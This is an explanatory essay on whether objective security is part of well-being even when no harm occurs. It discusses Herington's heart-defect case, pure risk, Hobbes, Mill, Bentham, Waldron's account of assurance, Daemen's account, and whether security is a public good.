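# Objective security as a good that can be lost without any harm occurring

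## What objective security is and how it differs from escaping harm

Objective security is how safe a person or a society actually is from losing something of value, whatever anyone believes or feels about it. A family living below a cracked dam has little objective security, even if nobody has seen the crack and the dam never gives way. Before the outcome is known, everyone agrees that the family has reason to want the dam repaired. If the dam holds and the family moves away years later without learning of the crack, some philosophers think the family lacked something good all that time. Others think it missed nothing, because it suffered no injury, fear or disrupted plans. The question belongs to the theory of well-being, which studies what makes a life go well for the person living it, and it also matters for the ethics of risk, compensation law and political philosophy.

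### Three lives

In *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, Herington (2019) makes the disagreement precise with a case adapted from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. Ava, Bao and Carol have had equally good lives when each has a heart scan on her thirtieth birthday. Ava's scan reveals a congenital defect that has a 30 percent chance of killing her suddenly in any given year, and she learns of it at once. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her she is healthy. Nobody ever discovers the mistake. Carol's heart is healthy, and she is told so. For the next ten years the three women have the same circumstances, choices, successes and failures. On their fortieth birthdays, all three die in a car accident.

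Bao was extraordinarily lucky to survive ten years with the defect. If the 30 percent chance of death applies afresh each year, her chance of surviving that long was 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent. She was slightly more likely than not to die within the first two years, since 0.7² = 0.49. People with such a defect would complete an average of about 2.3 full years out of the ten (0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁰). Bao lived through all ten, as did Carol, who could count on doing so, leaving other causes of death aside.

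On one view, Bao's life was as good as Carol's, and only Ava was worse off, because only she had to live with the knowledge that she might drop dead. On the other view, Bao was worse off than Carol too. Herington reports that many people would choose Carol's life over Bao's even knowing that the two would feel exactly the same, but he concludes that objective security adds nothing to a finished life.

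No one in the debate denies that Carol's prospects at thirty are far better than Bao's when judged ex ante, that is, while the outcome is still open. The dispute is about the ex post judgement, which compares the two lives after everything in them has happened. The two judgements are easy to confuse. Someone who says "I would rather be Carol" may be picturing herself at thirty with the decade still ahead of her, and that preference is not evidence about the finished lives. It is evidence only if she would still prefer Carol's life on the assumption that Bao gets her ten years.

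No one denies that security is instrumentally good, meaning good as a means to something else. A sound heart makes a person more likely to live to enjoy her friends and her work. Herington asks whether security is also "basically good". He counts a thing as basically good for someone if it is part of her well-being or necessary for enjoying some part of it. Planning, for example, may not be a component of a good life, but if achievement is, planning is basically good too, because no one can achieve an end without having planned and pursued it. Inheriting a million dollars is therefore not an achievement. A lucky person can do without a merely instrumental good. Bao reached forty without a sound heart, so if Carol's security was basically good, it must have given her something besides those ten years.

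### Three senses of security

Writers on security used to distinguish only between objective and subjective security. Herington divides subjective security into two kinds, believed and felt. Take a person S, a good G and a time t. Objective, or fact-relative, security is the objective probability of S's enjoying G, as fixed by how the world is at t. Believed, or belief-relative, security is the probability that S assigns to enjoying G, given what she believes at t. Felt security, or the affect of security, is the calm of not being anxious, which Herington treats as a feeling rather than a belief.

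G can be almost anything worth having, such as life, clean water, or a yearly income of at least $20,000. The period matters as much as the good. If Bao's risk is spread evenly over the year, her chance of surviving any single day is about 99.9 percent, but at thirty her chance of surviving the next ten years is 2.8 percent. Calling her "secure" or "insecure" is therefore not a definite claim unless the period is specified.

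With survival to forty as the good, and the thirtieth birthday as the time, the three women compare as follows.

| | Objective security | Believed security | Felt security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | low | low | low |
| Bao | low | high | high |
| Carol | high | high | high |

Bao and Carol differ only in objective security, so if Carol's life was better, that must be the reason.

People who believe they are secure usually feel secure too, but Herington gives cases where belief and feeling differ. People with anxiety disorders can be confident that they are safe and still not feel calm. An undocumented migrant on anti-anxiety medication may feel calm while believing that deportation is likely. Whether someone is actually secure can differ from both what they believe and what they feel. Welch, in *The Meaning of 'Security'*, gives the examples of the *Titanic*, most of whose passengers thought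 the ship unsinkable, and air travel, which people often think is less safe than it is. Welch takes the objective sense of security to be the fundamental one. "Feeling secure" can be rewritten as believing, rightly or wrongly, that one is secure, but no description of a state of mind can replace "being secure". This rewriting is not quite accurate, since the anxious person has the belief without the feeling. The objective sense is still fundamental, though, because the belief that one is secure is about the objective condition.

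Welch also argues that security comes in degrees and is never complete. The *Titanic* was in no danger from icebergs on the morning of April 14, 1912, but it was in danger just before midnight. Over a longer period, it was never perfectly safe from icebergs, boiler explosions or freak waves, however well built it was.

Daemen (2024), in *Just to be sure?*, objects to splitting security into separate senses. Probability, Daemen argues, is a scale like height or temperature, on which everybody has some score; even Ava scores 2.8 percent. Security in the ordinary sense is a condition that a person may be in. Daemen therefore prefers a single notion with three aspects that must all be present. A renter has security in her home when her landlord intends to keep letting it to her, she believes that he does, and she does not fear losing it. Her belief and her calm must both rest on her awareness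 of his plans. On this view, Bao lacks security, and so would a healthy woman who was convinced she was dying. This may well be closer to how people talk. But Herington's separate senses work better for deciding whether the facts matter on their own, because that test requires holding belief and feeling fixed while the facts vary.

The case also depends on what "objective probability" means. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the state of the world on Bao's thirtieth birthday already settled that her heart would last. Then, as Herington concedes, her chance of reaching forty was one all along, and she was exactly as secure as Carol. He replies that there are good reasons to treat the future as open, and that his argument works whether probability is a long-run frequency (about 97 in 100 people with the defect die of it within ten years), a built-in tendency of the world, or the confidence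 of an ideal observer who has the best account of nature's laws. The choice seems to matter more than he allows. If the ideal observer knows enough to foresee that Bao's heart will hold, she was never at risk and there is no puzzle. The case works only if the 30 percent is a real feature of her situation rather than a measure of anyone's ignorance.

### Pure risk and the comparative account of harm

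Bao's risk is what philosophers call a pure risk, one that never leads to the harm and that the person exposed never learns of. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, uses an almost identical example, a woman whose heart condition could be fatal under stress but who happens never to face enough stress. Ava's risk did not lead to the harm either, but Ava knew about it. Rowe points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that awareness of a risk can cause other harms, such as fear and anxiety, and a case that includes them is no longer pure.

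Usage of the term "pure risk" varies. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls a risk pure as long as it does not turn into harm, whether or not anybody notices it, and distinguishes two views of why such risks are harmful. The Constitutive Claim is that being at risk itself reduces well-being. The Contingent Claim is that risk is harmful because of what it brings about, such as distress. Bao's case can help us choose between these claims because her risk brought about nothing, whereas Ava's cannot because her life is worse than Carol's on either claim.

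On the most widely held account of harm, which is comparative, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* distinguishes this counterfactual account from a temporal one, on which a person suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. Few philosophers take the temporal account seriously, because counterexamples seem to refute it. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which presents a paper by Adam Wingårdh, describes counterfactual accounts as dominant, though Wingårdh argues against them.

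On the counterfactual account, the defect did not harm Bao, because she would have been no better off without it. If only the defect were removed, she would still have the same ten years, make the same choices and die in the same car. The same reasoning covers every pure risk, because a risk that never materializes and that nobody notices has no effect on the life of the person exposed to it. Yet people do care about such risks. Herington observes that few people regret having paid for insurance they never claimed on, or for safety features in a car that never crashed. Either they are confused, perhaps because they are still thinking ex ante, or the counterfactual comparison leaves something out.

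The second possibility remains open because the comparative account only compares levels of well-being and does not specify what well-being consists of. People who think security is part of a good life will judge that Bao is worse off, while people who do not will judge the two lives equally good. The account therefore cannot settle whether pure risk is a harm without a separate answer to whether security is a component of well-being.

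Changing the definition of harm does not remove this difficulty. Rowe and Stefánsson disagree about pure risk, but both use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which a harm is a setback to a person's legitimate interests. Everyone has an interest in staying alive, and Bao's defect did not set that interest back. We would still have to decide whether she also had an interest in being safe, which is the original question.

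### Why the risks are natural ones

Most examples in the literature involve one person putting another at risk. Rowe begins with a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices the car. Many readers feel strongly that something bad has happened to Adam. Herington thinks such examples are misleading. Beth treated Adam's life as something she was free to gamble with, which plausibly wrongs him by disrespecting his standing as an equal, whether or not it affected his well-being. Readers who sense this wrong can easily mistake it for Adam being worse off.

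A heart defect involves no disrespect and no culprit to resent, so if Bao's life still seems worse than Carol's, the reaction is more likely to be about well-being. But a case without culprits may leave out part of what people value in security, especially in politics, where the threats people want protection from mostly come from other people.

### The idea from Rome to Mill

In its oldest sense, "security" refers to a feeling. The Latin *securitas* combines *se*, "without", and *cura*, "care", as The Independent's *words* column explains. Hamilton, in *Tranquillity, Anger, and Caution* (2013), counts it among the technical terms Cicero chose to bring Greek ideas to Roman readers. In Stoic and Epicurean writing of the Roman period, it meant *ataraxia*, the calm of someone who has what he needs and sees nothing to fear in the future. Epicurus had held that happiness consisted of this calm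 and freedom from bodily pain.

Freedom from care can become carelessness. According to the University of Pittsburgh's Keywords Project, English speakers of the sixteenth century could use "security" to mean culpable complacency, a meaning that survives in the phrase "a false sense of security". When Hecate in *Macbeth* calls security "mortals' chiefest enemy", she means Macbeth's misplaced confidence that nothing can hurt him. In the terms used above, Macbeth feels secure and believes he is secure, but he lacks objective security, as he will soon discover.

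According to *From Homer to Hobbes and Beyond* (2009), *certitudo* (certainty) had largely replaced *securitas* by the end of the Middle Ages, but from Thomas Hobbes onward security became one of the most important terms of the modern state. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes argued that people give up the right to defend themselves and submit to a sovereign solely for the sake of security. On his definition, a man is in "the estate of security" if the only violence he can foresee against himself is violence that the sovereign's power could deter. In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Waldron says he thinks this is the closest Hobbes ever came to analysing the concept.

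The definition is odd by later standards because it mixes a belief (what the man can foresee) with a fact about the world (what the sovereign could deter). It also covers only human violence, so Bao, with her failing heart, could be in the estate of security. But it does not equate security with the absence of attacks. A few lines later, Hobbes wrote that agreements with no coercive power behind them give "no reasonable security" and leave people in the state of nature. So neighbours who kept such an agreement for years, out of good nature or luck, would be unhurt but still insecure.

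Two centuries later, after Jeremy Bentham had tied security to what people can expect to keep, John Stuart Mill called it "the most vital of all interests". Mill reasoned that one person needs other benefits that another doesn't, and that people can cheerfully give up many of them. But he thought nobody could do without security, because the value of every good "beyond the passing moment" depends on it. If whoever was momentarily stronger could take everything away the next instant, only the pleasure of the instant would be worth anything.

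Mill used this to explain what a right is. On his view, a person has a right to something when society ought to defend their possession of it. His illustration has the same structure as the case of Bao and Carol, with two men whose incomes are equal but not equally protected. A man who happens to earn three hundred pounds a year has no right to that sum, because society owes him only fair competition. A man who owns ten thousand pounds of three percent stock has a right to the three hundred pounds it yields each year, because society has undertaken to see that he gets it.

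Mill's argument does not quite establish that the protected man is better off if both are paid every year until they die. Taken strictly, his claim about the passing moment would make Bao's last decade nearly worthless, which is hard to believe when those ten years went as well as Carol's. Mill may have meant only that people cannot build anything if they know they could lose everything, but that claim is about believed security, which Bao had plenty of.

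### Lost, bad, harmful

Arguments about lost security often run together three claims that can come apart.

Someone has lost security if she is now less likely to keep some good than she was before. Showing this requires evidence about the world but no theory of well-being. Strictly speaking, Bao has not lost security, because her heart defect was congenital and she never had Carol's odds. She would have lost security if her heart had been sound until a virus damaged it on her thirtieth birthday.

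Calling the loss of security bad is an evaluation, and it can be a modest one. Nearly everyone accepts that the loss is bad ex ante. Herington agrees, and allows that people may have moral or political duties to protect others from grave risks, but denies that the loss makes a life worse ex post if no harm follows. Someone else might hold that the loss is bad in a way that doesn't depend on its being bad for any particular person.

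The most demanding of these claims is that the loss harms someone. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, analyses harm as being caused to be worse off, which requires a victim, a lower level of well-being and a cause. On this analysis, a person could be badly off for lack of security without having been harmed, if no event made her so. Philosophers who hold what Rowe calls a person-affecting view cannot separate badness from harm in this way, because they think an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If they also deny that pure risk is bad for the person exposed to it, they cannot object to imposing such a risk on the ground that doing so is bad.

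The difference matters in law. Rowe notes that tort law generally requires a foreseeable loss or harm before anyone owes compensation. If exposure to risk were itself a harm, many more acts would call for compensation, including Beth's drive past Adam. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is either never harmful or harmful in only a small range of cases, but does not infer that it is morally unimportant. If risk matters in many cases where it does no harm, its importance in those cases must come from something other than harm.

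## Waldron's account: safety that people can count on

Waldron took up the subject because of the political debate that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, when politicians and lawyers talked constantly about giving up some liberty for more security. Philosophers had long distinguished kinds of liberty, but hardly anyone had asked what security is. Waldron searched two leading journals of political philosophy and found no articles with "security" in the title, but seventy with "liberty" or "freedom". His essay "Safety and Security", published in 2006 and revised in 2012, examines what it means for individual people, and the populations they make up, to be secure. It leaves out national security, which concerns the power and integrity of the state, and collective security, which concerns relations between states.

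### Why physical safety is not enough

The essay starts from what Waldron calls the pure safety conception. On this view, a person is secure to the extent that she is alive, unharmed, and in no danger of death or injury. She becomes more secure against terrorism when her probability of being killed or injured in an attack goes down, and a population becomes more secure when this is true of many of its members. The conception is simple and wholly objective, and it fits the debate about terrorism because terrorists kill and injure people.

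Waldron thinks that defining security as safety alone leaves out too much. To support a richer definition, he asks why people want to be safe and argues that the same reasons lead them to want more than safety.

People want to protect their mode of life as well as their lives, and by this Waldron means their daily routines, the possessions that support those routines, and their reasonable hopes for how their lives will go. Suppose a family survives a long period of attacks by spending most of it in a sealed room. If the room is strong enough, the pure safety conception counts them as highly secure, which seems wrong. Waldron would not call people secure either if their daily routines carried on undisturbed but they had to give up the ordinary aspirations of pursuing a career, getting an education or raising a family. However, he does not think that security includes a promise of success.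 A shopkeeper who loses her customers to a better shop has no complaint about her security, though she would if looters could empty her shop whenever they liked.

This addition broadens the account without making it less objective, because a family's chance of keeping its home and livelihood is as much a fact about the world as its chance of surviving. Herington's definition of objective security already covers both.

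### Fear as part of insecurity

Waldron next adds a state of mind, fear, to his account of security. He argues that being afraid is part of what insecurity consists of, not just a reaction to danger. Fear can be debilitating in itself, and terrorists set out to cause it. It also doesn't vary in any orderly way with the probability of harm. Waldron concludes that reducing fear is itself an element of security, whether or not the danger also falls.

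Waldron sees that this creates a problem. Suppose that in 2006 many Americans were as afraid of terrorism as would have made sense in Israel, where attacks were more frequent. Should the American government have taken measures suited to Israel to calm them? Refusing seems condescending to people who are really suffering, but agreeing could be terrible for others, for example if nothing would calm the public except locking up every young Muslim man in the cities.

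Waldron refuses to define security by the facts alone and treat fear as a separate problem, because he thinks we should not define our concepts just to avoid difficult questions. He would rather admit that pursuing security is itself morally difficult than pretend that all the difficulty comes from its competition with other values.

This is a fair point about the ordinary concept, but Waldron gives no way of weighing danger against fear. If danger falls while fear rises, his account does not settle whether people have become more or less secure. It also implies that a government could improve one element of its citizens' security with a comforting lie. Suppose Bao's laboratory had discovered its mistake and told her about the defect when doctors had no treatment for it. Her heart would have been no worse, but she would have become less secure in Waldron's sense.

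### Assurance and Bentham's expectations

Waldron's last addition is assurance. On his account, people are secure only if they have an assurance of safety that they can rely on before they know how things will turn out, so it is not enough that they turn out to be safe.

His reason is that people want to do things with their lives, and many of those things take a long time. A woman who lives through a siege may be thankful afterwards, but during the siege she could hardly plant an orchard or begin a medical degree on the strength of a survival that she could not foresee. Waldron says that people cannot use their safety if it is only the lucky result of "a long process of shivering terror". Surviving does not give her back the years in which she could plan nothing. That is why someone can come through unharmed and still not have been secure. (Stephen John has since built an argument for the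 value of security on planning, as Herington reports.)

Waldron takes this idea from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose *Principles of the Civil Code* called the care of security the principal object of the laws. Human beings differ from animals, Bentham argued, because they feel pleasure and pain in anticipation. The law must therefore protect people from actual loss and also guarantee their possessions, as far as possible, against future loss. Bentham called this habit of looking ahead "expectation". It allows people to form a general plan of conduct, and it joins the separate moments of a life into a continuous whole. Disappointing an expectation, he thought, causes a distinct kind of pain.

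His main example was property. The Ames Foundation's *The Concept of Property and Some Illustrative Cases* reprints a passage in which Bentham imagines a man without laws who has killed a deer. The man can hope to keep the deer as long as nobody finds his cave, or as long as he stands guard and is stronger than his rivals. A farmer protected by law can enclose a field and work it for a distant harvest. Bentham compared the hunter's expectation to an almost invisible thread and the farmer's to a cable.

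If nobody finds the cave, the hunter eats his venison just as the farmer eats his bread. But in Waldron's terms the hunter was safe without being secure, because he could never have risked a year's work on the expectation of keeping the venison.

In a later chapter, Bentham divided the evils caused by attacks on property into four: not having the property, the pain of losing it, the fear of losing it, and the destruction of industry. He thought only the victim suffers from the first two, while fear and idleness spread through society. People who have not yet lost anything bury their treasure and enjoy what they own in secret. If the attacks continue, they stop working for anything beyond the needs of the day. Insecurity can therefore do great damage to people who are never robbed, but it does so through alarm. A landowner who had never heard of the robberies would go on ploughing and spending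 as before, and Bentham's analysis gives no reason to think he would suffer unless he was robbed himself.

Bentham believed that a person could suffer a loss without knowing about it. In his example, a slanderer talks my friend out of giving me a present that I never expected, and I have still lost the present. This does not support the view that Bao was worse off than Carol, because I end up without something I would otherwise have had, while Bao received all ten of her years.

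### A way of enjoying other goods

Waldron also takes Bentham's discussion of property to suggest that security may be more like a way of enjoying other things than a separate possession. Someone can enjoy her health, her home or her religious freedom securely or insecurely. Waldron finds something similar in Hobbes, who usually wrote about the security *of* something, such as life and limb. On this view, people who demand civil liberties are often demanding security too, because they want to know that the police will not break into their homes or imprison them arbitrarily.

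Waldron thinks liberty and security can conflict, even though security is partly a way of having liberty. A government can make people's lives safer by making their liberties less secure, for instance by allowing the police to search homes without a warrant. People who talk about a trade-off can restate it as a choice between assurance of safety and assurance of liberty, and Waldron does not think their opponents should play word games to stop them.

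A more serious argument would put security above every right. If nobody can enjoy any right without security, calling for a little more danger in order to preserve rights looks confused. Waldron (2009) took up this challenge, which he drew from the philosopher Henry Shue's work on basic rights, in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*. In "Safety and Security", he gives two reasons why security would not have absolute priority even if it were necessary for every right.

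One reason is that a necessary condition is worth supplying only if there is a practical chance of supplying the other conditions too. Waldron would have to train as an astronaut to visit the moon, but he has no reason to start training because he is not going anyway. The other reason is that it would be perverse to value security only for the sake of rights and then devote everything to security and nothing to the rights. A state that permanently abolished elections and jury trials to protect them would no longer have them to protect. Waldron thinks it can sometimes be better to enjoy a right precariously than to keep strengthening the conditions for enjoying it.

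Waldron also does not think that physical security matters only as a means. Many people fight to stay alive long after they have lost any prospect of enjoyment or independence, and he says that an account of security should respect this. He insists that the concept stay anchored in the physical safety of individuals, which is one reason he resists turning it into a purely communal good. People who cling to life in this way show that they value survival, and Bao did survive. Their example does not show that a low probability of death has a further value for someone who lives anyway, so it does not support the view that Bao lacked something valuable.

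### Guarantee, belief or both

The word "assurance" can mean an arrangement that actually protects people, or their confidence that they are protected. The two usually go together, so Waldron does not need to choose between them. In a case like Bao's, one is present without the other.

Suppose we add a fourth woman, Dana, to Herington's story. Her heart is as healthy as Carol's, but the laboratory that sent Bao a clean result sent Bao's real result to Dana, who now believes she has a 30 percent chance of dying each year. If we ignore other causes of death and treat a healthy heart as a guarantee of survival, which of the women have assurance depends on what assurance requires.

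| | An actual guarantee | Belief in a guarantee | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | no | no | no |
| Bao | no | yes | no |
| Carol | yes | yes | yes |
| Dana | yes | no | no |

Dana has an actual guarantee of safety but does not know it, so she cannot plan around it. She may decide against a long training course or put off having children, and she is likely to be terrified. Waldron wanted assurance so that people could build on their safety, which means the guarantee alone does not give Dana assurance.

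If belief were enough for assurance, Bao would have it, but so would people in much worse situations. Waldron quotes a story from the Book of Judges in which five spies from the tribe of Dan, looking for land to occupy, visit the town of Laish and find its people living in security, "quiet and unsuspecting". The tribe later comes back, kills the inhabitants and burns the town. The people of Laish felt secure, but they were not secure on an account anchored in physical safety.

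Bentham's definition has the same problem. He wrote that security of property consists in receiving no shock to an expectation "founded on the laws". A farmer might work his land for ten years under a deed that, unknown to anyone, a clerk had forged. Nothing disturbs his expectation, so in one way he seems to fit the definition. But his expectation was never really founded on the laws, because a court would have sided with the true owner.

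Waldron is most plausibly read as holding that assurance requires both a real guarantee and awareness of it. He says that the assurance people have in normal times depends on whether institutions such as fire brigades, hospitals, police forces and courts exist and are effective, so the protection must be real. He also says that people must be able to count on this protection in advance, and they can hardly do so if they have never heard of it.

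His later work on hate speech suggests a similar view. In *Dignity and Defamation*, Waldron (2010) starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that everyone else does too. Rawls thought that even this society would need an effective system of punishment, because people may not fully trust each other. The system would make them secure even if the courts never had to punish anyone. Waldron adds that the assurance of just treatment should be visible in public life. He is writing about dignity and equal standing, not undetected dangers, so this is only indirect evidence of what he would say about Bao. But his account does combine a working institution with public knowledge that it works.

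In *Moral Security* (2017), Wolfendale also treats pure safety accounts as inadequate, but agrees that security must include basic physical safety. Wolfendale's proposal, too, requires both a belief and a matching fact. As Daemen describes it in *Being Sure and Living Well* (2022), people have moral security when they believe that society will recognize their basic interests as morally important and society actually does so.

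If assurance requires both, Bao was not secure at any time between thirty and forty, but it does not follow that she was worse off than Carol. Waldron is analysing what security means, mainly so that people can think clearly about policy. He does not compare finished lives or argue that an unknown, unrealized risk is itself a harm. His reasons for wanting assurance also do not apply to Bao, who was not afraid, and who made the same plans as Carol and carried them out equally well. Ava is the one who survives through a long period of terror and so cannot use her safety. When Herington sets out the view that only Ava is worse off, he quotes Waldron's remark that fear is itself "something to be dreaded".

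Bao built her life on a guarantee that did not exist, which would have been a good reason to tell her about the mistake when she was thirty. Someone could try to extend Waldron's argument by appealing to this fact. But to show that her life went worse, they would also have to show that relying on a false guarantee is bad for a person even if the guarantee never fails, and Waldron does not argue for that.

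### Daemen's security as sureness

Daemen adopts the idea that security is a mode of relating to a good and asks what that mode consists of. Daemen's answer, "security as sureness", is the combination of fact, belief and freedom from fear that the renter had in her home. The factual part is that the person is "bound to enjoy" the good, meaning that an observer who knew all the relevant present facts would predict that she will enjoy it.

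Daemen's account of the emotional part differs slightly from Herington's. Herington describes a positive feeling of calm, like that of a lost toddler reunited with her parents. Daemen thinks the toddler feels relief, and that feeling secure is usually just an absence of fear that stays in the background of other experiences.

Sureness is close to assurance, if assurance is read as requiring both fact and belief, but sureness strictly requires freedom from fear. In Waldron's essay, fear counts against a person's security, but it is less clear that a single groundless worry would mean she was not secure at all. Daemen also allows for degrees, but only a person with no fear fully meets the ideal.

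The accounts also differ about what the facts have to be. Daemen's condition is about what will happen, and it does not require anyone to guarantee it. People can have security of good weather at the weekend, for example, although nobody controls the weather. Hobbes considered neighbours insecure if they kept a peace agreement that no one could enforce. On Daemen's account, their sureness is complete if it is in fact certain that they will keep the agreement, and they all believe this and feel no fear. A follower of Bentham would still want to know what made the agreement strong enough to rely on.

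Daemen is more explicit than Waldron about which parts of security make people better off. Being bound to have a nice house tomorrow does not improve someone's life today. The house will improve it when she has it. Believing that she will keep a good does benefit her, because she can do without precautions. Daemen borrows an example from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, in which a person who fears an attack on the street pays for taxis everywhere or stays at home. But the belief brings its full benefit only if it is true. Someone who is sure of her health and buys no insurance may regret it when she falls ill. Bao avoided worry and precautions, and she never suffered for her mistake.

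One suggestion in Daemen's paper might still separate Bao from Carol. On an objective theory of well-being, which allows some things to be good for people regardless of how they feel about them, a true belief may be worth more than a false one. Daemen finds it plausible that a person who rightly expects good health is already better off than someone who wrongly expects it, even if neither acts on the belief, but admits that not everyone will agree.

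This helps the case for objective security less than it first appears to. Bao was right that she would reach forty, but wrong that her heart was sound and that her chances were good. If those mistakes made her life worse, they did so because she was wrong about something important, not because she was in danger. If she had never had a scan or thought about her heart, she would have had the same 2.8 percent chance of reaching forty, but no false belief that could make her life worse.

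## Whether security is a public good

Bao's danger was hers alone, but many dangers threaten a whole community. Suppose a levee protects a town of 10,000 people. When sound, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in any given year. Then water slowly washes soil out of its core, and the yearly chance rises to 1 in 50. Nobody notices, and the levee never breaks. Over thirty years, a sound levee would have about a 3 percent chance of breaking, and the decayed one has about a 45 percent chance. The town has clearly become less secure, but it is harder to say who lost this security. Perhaps each resident lost some, or perhaps the town lost a single good that everybody shared.

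Waldron accepts that security has shared aspects, but he denies both that everyone has the same amount of it and that it belongs to the community rather than to the people in it. People often credit him with the stronger view that security is a public good, and other writers have used his earlier work to argue for that view.

### The economists' definition

In economics, a good is public if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Waldron takes his main example from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that defence, policing, and law and order go to practically everyone in a nation. A government could hardly withhold the army's protection from people who refused to pay for it, and protecting one citizen from invasion doesn't leave less protection for the others.

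The levee fits this definition well. It protects every house in the town, including those of people who pay no taxes, and a new family moving in does not reduce anyone else's protection.

If security were public in this sense, a government would seem to avoid the difficult problem of how to distribute it, because everyone would get the same amount. And when security declined, there would be no need to ask whose security had declined.

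Waldron calls Olson's example "a bit of a cheat". In it, all citizens share the good of belonging to a nation that its enemies do not attack. That good is public more or less by definition, but this does not mean that each citizen is equally safe from an attack.

The same is true of the town. Suppose 2,000 of its people live in low streets by the river and 8,000 on higher ground. A flood would kill 4 percent of the people in the low streets and 0.25 percent of the others, or 100 people in all. Each person's yearly chance of drowning would be as follows.

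| | Sound levee | Decayed levee |
|---|---|---|
| Low streets (2,000 people) | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Higher streets (8,000 people) | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 2 |

The decay multiplied everyone's risk of drowning by twenty, but the added risk was sixteen times as large in the low streets as on higher ground. Even after the decay, people on higher ground were in only slightly more danger than people in the low streets had been when the levee was sound. The whole town depends on the same levee, but each person's chance of drowning also depends on where they live.

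### Why some people are safer than others

Waldron gives three reasons why a government's efforts do not make everyone equally secure. One is that people differ in their exposure to a threat. Some regions are more vulnerable than others, and poverty can force people into danger. Waldron mentions poor people in Israel who had to travel by bus, which made them more likely to be victims of a terrorist attack.

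Another reason is that the authorities choose whom to protect and from which threats, and they may neglect some people or some threats. When money is short, towns and regions compete for it.

Finally, protective measures can put people in danger. If the police shoot suspected terrorists on sight, people who look like the suspects may become much less safe overall, because they are now in danger from the police as well as from terrorists. Waldron (2010), in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, gives the example of Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom police officers shot dead at a London Underground station in July 2005. The officers took him for one of the suspects they were looking for after that month's bombings, but he had nothing to do with terrorism.

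In *Tortura, sicurezza e argomenti*, Pintore (2010) thinks Waldron makes too much of this case. Police officers can always make mistakes, Pintore argues, and we should condemn and prevent the mistakes rather than infer that the policy discriminates. This is a reasonable reply to a charge of discrimination, but Waldron's point about security does not depend on that charge. An instruction to use deadly force against suspected bombers puts people who resemble the suspects at greater risk than others, whatever the officers' motives.

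Waldron does not deny that counter-terrorism has public benefits. If a small group of terrorists is planning large attacks, stopping that group protects many people at once, and none of them benefits at another's expense. But he objects to the assumption that security always works this way.

Private protection is another reason to doubt that security is a public good. Claassen, in *The Marketization of Security Services*, cites figures from 1999 according to which private security firms in the United States employed 1.5 million people and the public police 828,000. Customers would not pay these firms if everyone got the same protection free. Claassen also discusses the sociologist Diego Gambetta's account of the Sicilian mafia as a group of businesses that sell protection. These businesses have a reason to limit the number of their clients, because if they protected everybody, people could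 enjoy the protection without paying, as they can with Olson's army. Whether protection is a public good therefore depends partly on how its suppliers choose to provide it.

One person's protection can also reduce another's. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, whose account of protection agencies Claassen examines, observed that the worth of protection against other people depends on how strong they are. If my neighbour hires armed guards, I may be less safe. A river does not respond to a levee's height in this way, which is one reason flood defences are a better example of a public good than most protection against people.

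### Goods that people can enjoy only together

Even a good that is public in the economists' sense may benefit people individually. Each person benefits from clean air, for example, through their own lungs. Waldron contrasts such goods with communal goods, which a person can enjoy only in common with others. He and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz had both written about communal goods in earlier work, and Raz's examples include a tolerant society and a cultured society. Nobody could enjoy living in a tolerant society alone. The town's residents happen to share their flood protection because they live behind the same levee, but a rich resident could get much the same protection on their own by building a house on a private mound.

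Loader and Walker (2001), in *Policing as a Public Good*, argue that security is a communal good. According to Waldron, they draw on his earlier work on goods whose value to a society cannot be adequately expressed as their worth to its members individually. They say public safety "depends upon the texture of social relations and the density of social bonds". Very aggressive policing might make some people safer, but Loader and Walker think it would damage security as a public good because it would distribute civil liberties less fairly.

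Loader and Walker also defended security as a public good in a later book, *Civilizing Security* (2007). According to a summary by E-International Relations, part of their case is that security, together with the liberties it makes possible, allows a community to achieve any kind of common good. Taken alone, this would show only that a community needs security. That isn't enough to make security a public good, since a community also needs food, which people can consume individually.

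Waldron finds the communal view somewhat plausible, and parts of his essay support it. He observes that after terrorist attacks, people often make a point of carrying on with their ordinary lives in public. By doing so, they keep up a way of life that none of them could keep up alone. Waldron also describes security as something people provide for each other.

Waldron also thinks that people take what happens to others as a sign of what could happen to them. If the authorities make someone else less safe today for my sake, they may make me less safe tomorrow for another person's sake. Some people have little reason to worry about this. A white American, for example, may be confident that counter-terrorism measures will fall on people who look Arab. But Waldron thinks that even she may have lost something, because she now has to base her sense of security on being a white American rather than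 just on being an American.

Despite these concessions, Waldron insists that security is anchored in individual physical safety. He argues that the communal aspects of security add to the concern with harm and survival without replacing it. He describes the security of a community as a complex function of the safety of its members, and he rejects any "amiable communal alternative".

The levee example shows why he is right to insist on this. When the river washed soil out of the levee, the neighbours still trusted and helped each other as much as before. If security consisted only of social bonds, the town would have been as secure as ever, even though everyone in it had become twenty times more likely to drown.

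Social solidarity can also weaken without any loss of objective security. If the town council stops inspecting the levee because it does not care about the people in the low streets, but the levee happens to stay sound, the council's relationship with those residents has become worse, although nobody is in more danger of drowning than before. Solidarity may be a real good, and it may often help to protect people, but it is not the same as objective security.

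### How a society should share out security

If some people are safer than others, a society needs a principle for deciding how safe each person should be. Hobbes thought that a sovereign did his duty if he made every effort to provide for the welfare of "as many of them as possible for as long as possible", since he could act only through general laws. Waldron replies that Hobbes never shows why a sovereign must always act through general rules in matters of security. He also asks why we should want as much security as possible without caring who gets it.

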